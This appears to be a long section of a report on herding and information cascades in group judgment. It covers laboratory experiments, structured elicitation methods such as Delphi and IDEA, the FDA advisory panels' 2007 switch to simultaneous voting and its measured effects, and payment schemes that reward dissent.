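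The planner also has to control who goes first. When she cannot, Bahar and colleagues propose choosing a small set of observers who see everyone else's choices, while everyone else sees only the observers' choices. The first observer to decide will usually have seen many independent choices, and those who decide later can follow her. In simulations with 1,000 people and signals that were 60% accurate, about 92% of choices were right with twenty observers, compared with 69% when everyone saw everyone else's choices.

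When a committee makes a single decision at the end, all its members can be in the blind group, because none of them has to act on her own signal alone. If both answers are equally likely at the start, a majority of 100 independent votes, each 60% accurate, would be right about 98% of the time.

### People look when they can

*Information choice in a social learning experiment* (Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues, 2019) suggests that many members would look at other people's judgments even if the chair asked them to form their own view first. In the experiment, 128 people, most of them students in Edinburgh, took turns in groups of four to guess which of two urns was in use. Each player after the first chose between seeing the earlier guesses and seeing a ball drawn from the urn, which pointed to the right answer 2/3 of the time. A correct guess earned £5 if the experimenters randomly picked that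 round for payment.

Players in third position chose to see the earlier guesses instead of drawing a ball 59.1% of the time. Relying on those guesses would have made them right 63.9% of the time, compared with 66.7% for drawing a ball, because the two guesses were useless when they disagreed and the first two players did not always follow their own evidence. Players in fourth position chose the earlier guesses 83.6% of the time. If the first three players had all drawn a ball and followed it, the majority would have been right 74% of the time. But third players had often copied, so the actual figure was 66.2%, slightly below that for drawing a ball.

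This seems to contradict Weizsäcker's finding that people give their own signals too much weight. Duffy and colleagues argue that the design of the usual experiment produces that result. Participants get a signal automatically, and most of them decide when following others is the best choice, so most of the mistakes they can make involve following their own signals instead. A reviewer who has one afternoon and can read either the test results or her colleagues' assessments is more like the players in Edinburgh.

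Players in second position chose the earlier guess less often when others came after them, 17.2% of the time in a group of four compared with 27.6% in a pair. Some of them may have wanted to be useful to the people after them. Even so, a chair who wants independent judgments should hide each person's judgment from the others until everyone has committed to one.

### Evidence that never reaches the table

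Sealed judgments have a weakness when each member holds a different part of the evidence. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and four bad ones, and the other two had four of each. When every student read all the information, 67% preferred the best candidate before discussion, and 83% of the groups chose him.

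In other groups, Stasser and Titus gave each student all four of the best candidate's bad points but only two of his eight good ones. Together, the four students still had the full list and could have pooled it, but fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate. They talked mostly about what everyone had read and about points that supported the choice they had come in with. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) reviewed 65 experiments of this kind and found that groups with divided evidence were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all of it.

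A sealed vote would not have helped these students, because most of them would have voted for the wrong candidate. They needed to exchange evidence, and it seems to matter whether a group does this before or after members share their preferences. Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt (2010) found that people who learn one another's preferences at the start of a discussion pay less attention to the information that follows and make worse decisions. So a chair should collect the first judgments privately and have members go through the evidence before anyone sees how the others would vote.

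### What discussion does to estimates

Experiments on numerical estimates appear to conflict on whether people should influence one another at all. For *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about geography and crime, in sessions of twelve. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average answer for some questions, everyone's answers for others, and no answers for the rest. Seeing other answers brought the students' own closer together and made them more confident, but it did not make the group's average more accurate. In a reply, Simon Farrell pointed out that the individual estimates had improved. As in a cascade, each person gained by learning from the others, but the group's answers became less varied.

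In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (2020), Zhi Da and Xing Huang found the same pattern outside the laboratory. They studied Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs forecast company earnings, and tracked which forecasts users viewed before submitting their own. Users who viewed more forecasts made better individual forecasts but relied less on their own knowledge, which made the average forecast worse. Those users may have differed in other ways, so Da and Huang worked with the site to hide other people's forecasts for randomly selected stocks and users. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate, and in November 2015 Estimize began hiding existing forecasts from all users until they had made their own. This is the best field evidence for collecting judgments first, because the site hid forecasts at random and the forecasts could be checked against the earnings companies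 later reported.

People in both studies saw numbers without the reasons behind them. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017), participants could talk to each other. A speaker at a public event asked an audience of 5,180 people to estimate eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone first wrote down their answers alone. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on an answer to each. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions alone again.

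The average of four group answers had 49.2% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Individual answers also improved, with 31% less error after the discussion. When people answered again without having discussed a question, the error of the averaged answers fell by less than 3%. Navajas and colleagues also tried seven simple rules for combining each group's five first answers, such as taking the median or favouring the most confident person, but the groups' own answers were more accurate than the results of any of these rules. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together.

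This result supports an ordinary committee meeting less than it seems to. One group's answer was no better than the average of five independent answers, and two groups' answers were no better than the average of ten. The advantage appeared only with three or more groups. Discussion made people within a group agree more and made the groups differ more from each other, so the errors of separate groups partly cancelled out. An organisation with fifteen reviewers might therefore do better with three separate panels of five than with one large meeting. The questions also tested general knowledge, where one person's reasoning can correct a whole group, and this may happen less often in a safety review.

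Other work suggests that influence between members can help or harm a group's judgment. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer, 2012) concludes from a model that the effect depends on how diverse and how accurate the first estimates are. *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total, and found that the effect depends on the spread of the first estimates together with how far a few people dominate the exchange. A chair cannot know either factor in advance, but if she collects the first estimates in writing, she can at least see how diverse they were and whether the group later moved towards its loudest member.

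### Three procedures

The nominal group technique, which Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed around 1970, is one of several established procedures that combine private judgment with some exchange of views. Members sit in the same room and begin by writing down their ideas in silence. They then take turns reading out one idea at a time, and the facilitator lists them all without debate. The group discusses each item, mainly to make sure everyone understands it. Finally, members rank or rate the items privately, and the facilitator adds up the scores. Since everyone must contribute from a written list, a member can't quietly drop a point after hearing what her colleagues think. But her colleagues will know the point is hers, which may discourage a junior member from writing it down.

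The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, collects judgments anonymously. Experts who never meet answer a questionnaire, and a facilitator sends back a summary, usually the median and the range of the middle half of the answers. Experts whose answers fall outside that range may have to give reasons, which the facilitator passes on without names. Everyone then answers again, and the rounds continue until the answers stop changing much. The facilitator takes the final median as the group's answer. According to a review of earlier work in *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022), Delphi leads to better decisions than uncontrolled group discussion in many domains.

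Delphi answers nearly always converge, but that doesn't necessarily mean they have become more accurate. In an early RAND exercise, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000, and by the end the highest was about twice the lowest. Lorenz's students also converged and grew more confident, but their average didn't become more accurate. A facilitator who sends back only medians largely repeats that experiment, so the most valuable part of the summary is the reasons people give for their answers.

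The IDEA protocol, a more recent method that ecologists and risk analysts use, makes those reasons central. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Each expert studies the question alone and privately submits a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, along with her reasons.
2. The facilitator shows everyone the anonymous estimates, and the experts discuss their evidence and clear up differences in how they understood the question. They do not have to agree.
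3. Each expert privately submits a second set of estimates.
4. The facilitator combines the second estimates mathematically, often by taking a simple average.

IDEA fits the experimental results most closely, with two reservations. First, the experts see one another's figures before they discuss the evidence. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's results are evidence against this order, though a facilitator could easily reverse it. Second, IDEA takes a simple average of the experts' probabilities, which is the wrong way to combine them when everyone starts from the same strong expectation, as the seven reviewers did. Discussion reduces this second problem if it works well, because a reviewer who hears about five other alarms will revise her own probability sharply. If it works badly, the facilitator can count the alarms herself from the reasons given in the first step.

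These procedures take time, and Delphi can take weeks. The US drug panels adopted a much simpler procedure. Members discuss the evidence openly, then all vote at the same time.

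## What happened when US drug panels stopped voting in turn?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs and medical devices can go on sale in the United States. For its hardest cases, it consults panels of outside experts called advisory committees. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees*, describe how the drug panels work. A panel usually has 6 to 18 voting members and meets in public for a day. The company and the FDA's staff present their evidence. The members then question them, discuss the evidence, and vote on questions such as whether the drug is safe enough to sell.

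The FDA usually follows this advice, though it does not have to. Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou report in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* that the agency follows 82% of majority recommendations and 97% of unanimous ones. If a panel is unanimous only because its members copied one another, the FDA may give its advice more weight than it deserves.

### The change in 2007

Until 2007, panel members voted aloud. The chair chose someone to start, and each member in turn gave her name, her vote and her reasons. The order usually followed the seating plan. At a 1999 meeting about the painkiller Vioxx, the first member to vote said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question" (transcript quoted in Newham and Midjord, 2021, *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*).

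The manufacturer, Merck, withdrew Vioxx in 2004, and critics accused the FDA of missing the danger. In February 2005, another panel narrowly voted in favour of Vioxx and a similar drug, Bextra. According to Urfalino and Costa, the *New York Times* then commissioned a study that found 10 of the 32 members had financial ties to drug companies. The FDA began to reform its panels in response to recommendations from the Institute of Medicine and pressure from Congress, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA advisory committee changes* (2007).

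Since the start of August 2007, all members have voted at the same time, at first by raising their hands and from 2009 by pressing electronic buttons. After the chair announces the result, each member states her vote for the record and can explain it.

In its 2008 guidance, *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings*, the FDA gave the risk of "momentum" as a reason for the change and cited papers on herding by the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Steven Callander. It thought a passionate audience might make the problem worse. It was also concerned that remarks made during the vote could change how later members understood the question. Urfalino and Costa regard this concern as an important and neglected part of the reform. A member who explained her vote as she cast it could attach her own conditions to a "yes", so the FDA could not be sure that everyone had answered the same question.

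### Why the votes stayed public

The FDA dismissed secret ballots in one sentence, saying that each opinion should be identified with the expert who holds it. Urfalino and Costa found no sign that anyone, even the FDA's critics, had seriously considered secret ballots. They were surprised, because a secret ballot would also stop early voters from influencing later ones and might protect members from pressure by drug companies.

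They suggest that the explanation lies in what people feared. A secret ballot protects a voter from someone who could punish or reward her for her vote. The critics were more worried that members would willingly side with the industry, which secrecy would make harder to detect. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham drew a similar distinction in 1791, arguing that votes should be open unless openness would put voters at the mercy of particular interests.

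Urfalino and Costa's other reasons include that the panels help expose the agency's work to public scrutiny and that their votes are often unanimous. Of the 38 votes they examined, 17 were unanimous, and a unanimous result reveals how everyone voted even if the ballot is secret.

Under the new procedure, a member cannot learn from earlier votes, but she knows that her colleagues, the company and the press will hear her vote a few minutes later. If she is afraid of being the only one to vote a certain way, simultaneous voting helps only because she does not yet know whether anyone else will vote the same way.

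### Fewer unanimous votes and broader discussions

Chan and Markou collected the transcripts of 563 meetings held from 1999 to 2016, at which panels voted on 1,091 questions about particular drugs and devices. About 45% of the votes were unanimous before the change and 26% after. The later meetings also differed in the products they reviewed, the number of questions and the make-up of the panels, which explains part of the fall. After adjusting for these differences, Chan and Markou estimate that the change in procedure reduced the chance of a unanimous vote from 44.5% to 32.1%.

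The herding models that the FDA cited contain no discussion, but panels talk for hours before they vote. Chan and Markou argue that the voting rule affects this discussion. When members vote in turn, most can expect to hear some colleagues' votes and reasons before voting themselves, so they have less need to ask questions beforehand. When everyone votes at once, a member who wants to know what her colleagues think has to find out during the discussion.

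One member's knowledge can be important. Chan and Markou mention a panel that reviewed the Lap-Band, a weight-loss device whose maker had followed patients for two years. Some members warned that two years was too short, and serious complications later emerged, often after about ten years of use.

Chan and Markou measured how varied each discussion was using software that represents words as points in a space of 100 dimensions, with words of similar meaning close together. A discussion that covers many subjects uses more spread-out words. After the change, this spread increased by about 3.3% per dimension on average, and yearly estimates show a jump between 2006 and 2008. Members also spoke for more equal lengths of time, and the share of questions they addressed to a fellow member by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%.

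These changes are small, and a wider vocabulary is only an indirect sign that members shared more of what they knew. The spread fell slightly along the five dimensions in which the words varied most, and rose along nearly all the others.

Meetings with more varied discussions were less likely to end in unanimity. Chan and Markou calculate that more varied discussion accounts for 52.5% of the fall in unanimous votes. The remaining effect of the voting rule was almost as large but no longer statistically significant, and the estimate is so imprecise that this effect could be zero or as large as the entire fall. The study is therefore good evidence that copying may not be the whole explanation, but it does not show that copying was unimportant.

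The calculation also assumes that nothing else made discussions more varied and votes more divided. A controversial drug could do both. Another possible cause is the FDA's guidance, which advised chairs to encourage a robust discussion and ask for every member's views before the vote. Following this advice may have broadened discussions even if the voting rule gave members no new reason to question each other.

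### How many votes did copying change?

Newham and Midjord tried to measure copying directly. They collected 10,466 individual votes on 813 questions about drugs, cast from 1996 to August 2014. Panels were unanimous on 48% of questions when members voted in turn and on 29% when they voted simultaneously.

Newham and Midjord could not tell from this difference alone how many members copied, so they fitted a model to the votes. In the model, each member has private evidence of varying strength about the right answer. Some members rely only on their own evidence, while others also consider the votes they have heard. Newham and Midjord estimated the share of each type mainly from the exact order of "yes" and "no" votes when panels voted in turn. They used the simultaneous votes to help estimate how good the members' own evidence was.

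Researchers found that about half of the panel members took earlier votes into account, but that this changed only about 9% of the votes cast in turn. In their model, a member's own evidence points to the wrong answer only 20% of the time, so most members would have voted the same way without hearing anyone else.

True cascades must have been rare on these panels, since about half of the members ignored earlier votes. Temporary members, whom the FDA invites for a particular meeting, were more likely than regular members to take earlier votes into account (55% compared with 38%).

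Even a small amount of copying can greatly increase unanimity. The panels cast about 13 votes per question, so 9% is roughly one vote per question, and one dissenting vote is enough to prevent unanimity. Newham and Midjord simulated panels under both rules:

| Starting belief that "yes" is correct | Unanimous, voting in turn | Unanimous, voting simultaneously |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 9% |
| 80% | 43% | 29% |

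Copying had much less effect on the size of the majority. In the real votes, the average majority was 87% when panels voted in turn and 84% when they voted simultaneously. The new rule may therefore have helped mainly by showing the FDA more disagreement, and less often by changing a panel's conclusion.

Newham and Midjord also calculated how often someone who read all the votes would reach the right conclusion. Simultaneous voting did better on average, especially when members' evidence was weak. They explain that voting in turn did worse because the panel occasionally followed a few mistaken early votes. This does not settle Wiedman's argument for voting in turn, which depends on competent members being less likely to copy, because in Newham and Midjord's main model, members who copy have evidence as good as everyone else's.

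Most of the panels probably did not have a serious problem with strong shared expectations, which can make even simultaneous votes uninformative. Newham and Midjord estimate that members' initial belief that "yes" was the right answer ranged from 44% to 84%, depending on the question. Evidence that is right 80% of the time would outweigh all but the highest of these.

### How the two explanations fit together

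In Newham and Midjord's simulations, copying alone increases unanimity by 14 to 16 percentage points. Chan and Markou's adjusted estimate of the total change is only 12 points, and they attribute about half of it to discussion. The studies cover different years and products, but they seem to attribute some of the same effect to different causes.

Each study leaves out something that the other measures. Newham and Midjord assume that members' own evidence was equally good and equally independent under both rules. If broader discussions after 2007 left members with more varied opinions, the estimated drop in copying would include some of that change. Chan and Markou did not examine whether members followed the votes just before theirs. Copying probably fell and opinions probably became more varied, but the evidence does not show how large each effect was.

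If the only problem is that members copy earlier votes, a chair can wait until the discussion ends to announce that everyone will vote simultaneously. If the voting rule also affects how hard members work to learn from each other, they need to know the rule before the discussion begins. The FDA tells chairs to announce the voting method at the start of the meeting, which works in either case.

*Innovation Adoption by Committee* gives further evidence that discussion matters. Canen and Iaryczower (2024) modelled FDA panels from 2007 to 2020, using members' votes and presenters' answers to members' questions. They estimate that halving or removing discussion time would generally make recommendations much less accurate.

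In Canen and Iaryczower's model, unlike the others in this report, members have no private evidence. They all learn from the same answers, and they disagree because they start with different beliefs or because some worry more about approving a bad drug and others about rejecting a good one. Canen and Iaryczower estimate that 4 of the 15 committees would make the right recommendation less than half the time, almost entirely because of how their members weighed these two errors. If they are right, those committees would gain little from a better way of collecting private evidence.

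### The order of speaking still matters

Members who vote at the same time still speak one after another in the discussion. In *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?*, Broniatowski and Magee studied meetings from 1997 to 2005 at which the panel that reviews heart and circulatory devices did not vote unanimously. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority. This was true both when the panel voted in turn and when it voted simultaneously, as it evidently did at some meetings even before 2007.

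The study excluded unanimous votes, so it left out any panel in which all the later members had copied the first few. This may be why the result seems to contradict herding, which predicts that later speakers will join the majority. Early speakers may also persuade their colleagues, so that a member who disagrees and speaks late finds that most people have already made up their minds. Or members with unusual views may have tended to sit in particular places. Newham and Midjord found that the voting order on drug panels was unrelated to members' education or to whether they were regular or temporary, but this device panel may have been different.

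If early speakers have more influence, a simultaneous vote comes too late to prevent that influence. The chair could change who speaks first from one question to the next, or ask members for a private judgment before the discussion as well as a vote after it.

### Did the recommendations improve?

A good voting procedure should lead to better decisions as well as more disagreement. Chan and Markou followed new drugs that a panel had recommended and the FDA had approved. They counted a recommendation as a mistake if the drug later left the market because it was unsafe or ineffective, or if the FDA later added or strengthened a boxed warning, the agency's most serious safety warning.

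| Outcome | Panel voted in turn | Panel voted simultaneously |
|---|---|---|
| Panel recommended approval | 78 of 116 (67.2%) | 155 of 215 (72.1%) |
| FDA approved a recommended drug | 70 of 78 (89.7%) | 145 of 155 (93.5%) |
| Approved drug later left the market | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Drug approved without a boxed warning later received one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Drug approved with a boxed warning later received a stronger one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

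All three kinds of mistake became less common. Approval rates rose slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount, so the panels did not achieve this by rejecting more drugs. Nobody can tell whether the panels also rejected fewer good drugs, because a rejected drug rarely reaches the market.

The fall in withdrawals is based on only eleven drugs. If the voting rule had made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large, in either direction, nearly one time in five. The fall in new boxed warnings is much harder to explain by chance.

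Safety problems have also had less time to appear in drugs approved later. Chan and Markou allowed for this with a survival analysis, which compares how quickly problems appear among drugs that are still under observation. The estimates for new boxed warnings and withdrawals favoured simultaneous voting, while the estimate for stronger warnings favoured voting in turn. Only the result for new boxed warnings was statistically significant.

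Even the significant result looks too large. It implies that the risk of a new boxed warning at any given time after approval fell by 94%, compared with about 73% in the raw figures. The analysis adjusts for more than a dozen features of the meetings, but only 20 of the drugs received a new warning, so its estimate of the effect's size is unreliable.

The figures also fit another explanation. Before the change, 27 of the 70 approved drugs (39%) had a boxed warning from the start, compared with 77 of 145 (53%) afterwards. Perhaps the panels had become better at spotting dangers in advance. But the FDA decides what goes on the label, and after the Vioxx affair its staff may have become quicker to require a warning whatever the panel said, which would have left fewer drugs needing one later.

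All the panels changed their voting rule at the same time, so Chan and Markou had no unchanged panels to compare them with. Anything else that changed around 2007 could have affected the results. For example, the FDA made it harder for experts with financial ties to drug companies to serve. Panels with more such ties had slightly more varied discussions, so the FDA's restriction is unlikely to explain why discussions became broader, but it could have affected the recommendations. The mix of drugs may also have changed, since the study includes nearly twice as many drugs from the second period, which was only slightly longer than the first.

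Chan and Markou tried to rule out such causes. Their findings on votes and discussions held up when they looked only at the three years before and after the change, compared meetings with the same chair, or included only panels with mostly the same members. The evidence that simultaneous voting reduced unanimity is therefore fairly strong, but there is much weaker evidence that it made approved drugs safer. In Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, Chan says that decisions made by simultaneous voting are "more than twice as effective", but a comparison of six withdrawals with five is too little evidence for that claim.

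### Whether panels should vote at all

The FDA later consulted its panels much less often. *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the agency consulted a panel on 55% of the drugs it approved in 2010, but on only 6% of those it approved in 2021. In 2021 it also approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although its panel clearly opposed this. Robert Califf, then head of the agency, suggested in several interviews that votes could be useful but were not necessary at every meeting.

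Panel members disagreed. The Federation interviewed 30 current and former members in 2024, and 87% of them gave voting the highest rating for importance. In a separate survey of more than 400 members, 95% wanted to keep votes on the benefits and risks of products. These answers show that members value their votes, but not that the votes improve the FDA's decisions. A discussion without a vote can still bring out evidence. But if Chan and Markou are right, members who do not have to commit to an answer at the end would have less reason to question one another.

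In 2025, Califf's successor, Marty Makary, began to replace the advisory committees with a different kind of meeting. *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees*, from the National Center for Health Research, reports that he called the committees "bureaucratic, long, often conflicted, and very expensive" and said he would rely more on what he called expert panels. The first, in July 2025, discussed the boxed warnings on hormone therapy for menopause. Its members gave short presentations one after another, and the FDA did not ask them to deliberate together or make a joint recommendation. In November the agency announced that it would remove the warnings, and Makary said the decision was based on the panel.

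C. Joseph Ross Daval and Aaron Kesselheim, of Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, argue that such panels may break the federal law on advisory committees. Craven (2026), in *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements*, reports their view that the FDA seemed to have chosen many speakers because it already knew they agreed with its position. If so, the agency could learn little from their agreement, whatever order they spoke in.

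Formal panels were voting again by the summer of 2026. In June, one unanimously supported Moderna's flu vaccine, as Alvarado (2026) reported in *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*. In July, another considered whether pharmacies should be allowed to prepare certain peptides, unapproved drugs popular with followers of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. It voted 8 to 6 in favour of two of them, with one abstention, according to RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*.

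A vote this close is hardly a sign of herding, but the panel's membership was a problem. Before the meeting, Perrone (2026) had reported in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* that some members promoted the products. With a majority of two, the choice of members could easily have decided the result, and no voting procedure can correct for that.

The same month, a panel voted against a cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). The next day, another panel supported a melanoma drug despite concerns among the FDA's own scientists (Gardner, 2026, *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*). Makary has since left, and in December 2026 Sara Brenner was acting commissioner. The FDA still lists its 2008 guidance as final. The guidance does not specify when a panel should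 vote, but it recommends that members vote simultaneously when they do.

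## Does it work to reward people for being right against the majority?

A panel member who votes in turn copies her colleagues because this gives her the best chance of being right. The FDA dealt with this by hiding earlier votes. An organisation can instead leave the votes visible and change the rewards, so that a member gains more by reporting her own evidence than by copying.

Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, compared three ways of paying people in an urn experiment like Anderson and Holt's. When they paid each person for being right themselves, cascades started in 78% of rounds. When they paid everyone according to whether the majority was right, cascades became much rarer. When they paid people more for matching the majority than for being right, cascades were common again.

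Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues (2019), in *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, found something similar when groups estimated quantities. People who saw each other's answers gave more similar ones if they were paid for their own accuracy. Paying them for the group's performance made their answers more diverse and the group more accurate. The wider evidence is mixed, though. *The power of social influence*, a replication of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, cites a study of stock-price predictions in which individual pay made people conform less.

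### Paying for the group's success

The running example shows why group pay helps and how weak its effect can be. Five reviewers vote in turn on whether a product is safe, and each has a signal that is right 2/3 of the time. The first two follow their signals and vote "safe". The third has an "unsafe" signal, which leaves the odds at 2 to 1 that the product is safe.

If she says "safe", the majority is settled and is right with probability 18/27. If she says "unsafe", the last two reviewers can still outvote the first two, and the majority is right with probability 20/27, provided the last two follow their own signals. A reviewer who cares only about the group's result should therefore report her signal. But doing so cuts her own chance of being right from 2/3 to 1/3.

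The Noisy Channel's blog post on this example, *Information Cascades, Revisited* (2012), points out that she would still copy if half her pay depended on her own vote and half on the group's. For her to stop copying, more than 82% of her pay would have to depend on the group's. With eleven reviewers, the figure rises to 88%, because one vote is less likely to change the result. Few employers could go that far, since a reviewer's own record also affects her reputation and career.

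### A reward that cancels the pull of the majority

In *Optimising Collective Accuracy Among Rational Individuals in Sequential Decision-Making with Competition*, Mann (2022) derived a payment that depends on each person's own accuracy but removes the advantage of copying. If a signal is right with probability p, the odds that it is right are Q = p/(1−p). A correct answer earns one unit, divided by Q once for each earlier person who chose it, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

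When p is 2/3, Q is 2. The first correct "safe" earns 1, the next 1/2 and the next 1/4. Suppose two reviewers have said "safe" and nobody has said "unsafe". The third reviewer's expected pay is:

| Her signal | Chance the product is safe | Expected pay for "safe" | Expected pay for "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | 2/3 | 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 | 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 |
| "Safe" | 8/9 | 8/9 × 1/4 = 2/9 | 1/9 × 1 = 1/9 |

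Following her signal pays twice as much in both cases.

The same thing happens after any sequence of votes. Suppose *a* of the earlier votes were "safe" and *b* were "unsafe", and everyone followed their own signals. Together, these votes multiply the odds that the product is safe by Q^(*a*−*b*). The rule makes the reward for a correct "safe" 1/Q^(*a*−*b*) times the reward for a correct "unsafe". The two effects cancel, so only the reviewer's own signal matters. Everyone before her had the same incentive, so she can assume that they followed their signals too.

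The votes are then independent, and the majority is as accurate as in a simultaneous vote. With eleven reviewers, the chance of a correct majority rises from 71% to 88%. However, the share of correct individual votes falls from about 70% to 67%, because reviewers no longer learn from each other. Mann concludes that an organisation using such a scheme must tolerate more individual mistakes.

The organiser can also limit the cost in advance, because total pay for either answer stays below Q/(Q−1) units however many people take part, where Q is the odds that a signal is right. The limit is 1.33 units when signals are right 80% of the time, 2 when they are right 2/3 of the time and 5.5 when they are right 55% of the time. Mann considers it an advantage that the hardest questions get the largest budgets.

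But this limit leaves late reviewers with very little to earn. Suppose a unit is $1,000 and ten reviewers have all said "safe". An eleventh with an "unsafe" signal can expect $1.95 for reporting it and 97 cents for copying the others. Reporting the signal still pays more, but such a small reward would hardly persuade anyone to spend a day on the evidence.

### When hiding votes is not enough

A committee chair can get independent votes more easily with a sealed ballot than with such rewards. Mann argues that many settings don't allow this. Buyers on a review site see earlier ratings, and scientists who referee a paper often know its author's reputation, from which they can infer what earlier referees thought of her work.

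Unequal rewards can also solve a problem that a sealed ballot does not. The seven reviewers in the section on collecting judgments before discussion started with odds of 9 to 1 that a product was safe, so they voted "safe" even when their own signals were alarming. Mann assumes even starting odds, but his reasoning extends to this case. If the organiser divides the reward for a correct "safe" by 9, a reviewer with an alarming signal expects to earn 1/11 of the full reward for "safe" and 2/11 for "unsafe", so she reports the alarm. A reviewer with a reassuring signal still expects to earn more by saying "safe". The votes then reveal all seven signals, and the chair can combine them with the starting odds.

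### Setting the reward too high

The organiser has to know roughly how accurate the signals are. After two "safe" votes, the third reviewer reports her signal if a correct "unsafe" is worth between 2 and 8 times as much as a correct "safe". Mann's rule makes it worth 4 times as much. If the organiser overestimated the reviewers' accuracy and divided the reward for "safe" by 3 for each earlier "safe" vote, a correct "unsafe" would be worth 9 times as much. The third reviewer would then vote "unsafe" whatever her signal, and her vote would be as uninformative as one in a cascade.

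The margin for error shrinks as the majority grows. When one answer leads by ten votes, the divisor must lie between about 1.87 and 2.14. Mann's own calculations are more encouraging, partly because he judges a scheme by how often the final majority is right. In groups of up to 25, whose members had evidence of varying strength, many imperfect divisors did better than a flat reward for being right. The range of divisors that did better was wider for easier questions and larger groups, and narrow for questions on which people did little better than chance. Very large divisors did worse than a flat reward, and rewarding people for agreeing always reduced the group's accuracy. Mann suggests starting with a small penalty for popular answers and raising it gradually.

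Starting with a low reward also makes sense because people copy others less readily than the model assumes, as Weizsäcker found. A reward that exactly offsets a rational person's incentive to follow the majority could lead a real participant to dissent even when she privately agrees with the majority.

### Paying people to study what others ignore

People can also herd when they choose what evidence to collect. A sealed ballot is little help if every reviewer has read the same test report.

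Mann and Helbing (2016) modelled this choice in *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*. In their model, an outcome, such as whether a company's profits will rise, depends on many unrelated factors, some more important than others. Each factor points up or down, and their weighted sum determines the outcome. Each person studies one factor and votes the way it points, and the majority vote is the group's prediction. Over time, people switch to the factors their more successful colleagues are studying.

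Suppose four factors determine the right answer, and one matters twice as much as each of the others. A person who studies the big factor is right 7/8 of the time, and one who studies a small factor is right 5/8 of the time. If everyone earns a flat reward for being right, everyone studies the big factor, and the group is wrong whenever all three small factors point the other way.

Mann and Helbing's minority reward goes only to people who are right when fewer than half of the others are. If everyone studies the big factor, no one earns it. Someone who switches to a small factor earns it the one time in eight that the group is wrong, so others begin to copy her. If two-fifths of the group end up studying the big factor and one-fifth end up studying each small one, the vote always matches the outcome.

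Mann and Helbing simulated problems with up to 10,000 factors. They compared minority rewards with a flat reward and with a market-style reward, in which everyone who is right shares a fixed prize. They also calculated how well a group would do if it simply divided its attention equally. With 10,000 factors, the results were:

| Arrangement | What people study | Group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flat reward | Almost everyone studies the most important factor | Barely above 50% |
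| Market-style reward | The most important 10% of factors | About 65% |
| Equal attention | Every factor equally | About 80% |
| Minority reward | Every factor, in proportion to its importance | Nearly 100% |

Sharing a prize makes popular factors less attractive, but not enough to get people to study minor ones. A minor factor predicts the outcome so poorly on its own that studying it is never worthwhile, even though thousands of such factors together determine the outcome.

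Mann and Helbing go further than their model can support when they conclude that financial and prediction markets may neglect a great deal of useful information. Each person in the model sees one factor and casts one vote, but a real trader can study several factors and bet more when she is more confident. The near-perfect result also requires many more people than factors.

Minority rewards also have a practical problem. They pay out only when the majority is wrong, so the better they work, the less often anyone earns them. Mann and Helbing's simulations rescaled the rewards to keep average pay constant. To do the same, a real organiser would have to promise larger prizes as majority errors became rarer, and people would have to believe the promise.

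This reward would also work badly when people vote in turn. If the first three of five reviewers say "safe", the fourth can earn nothing by agreeing with them, so she says "unsafe" whatever her evidence.

### How much dissent is worth having

If more dissent helps later people but harms the dissenter, there should be a best amount of it. *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism* (Smith, Sørensen and Tian, 2021) works out that amount for people who act one after another, each in their own interest. It imagines a planner who wants everyone to do well but gives less weight to people further in the future. The planner cannot see anyone's signal but can decide how each person should act on it.

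They illustrate the problem with a professor who chooses between two styles of research, only one of which is right. His student sees his choice before making her own. The professor's private evidence for the less likely style is never very strong. If he cares only about his own success, he ignores this evidence whenever he initially gives that style a chance of 1/3 or less. If he cares only about his student's success, he ignores it only when the chance is 1/5 or less. Between these two figures, a professor who cares only about his student's success sometimes writes a paper he expects to fail, because she can learn from his choice.

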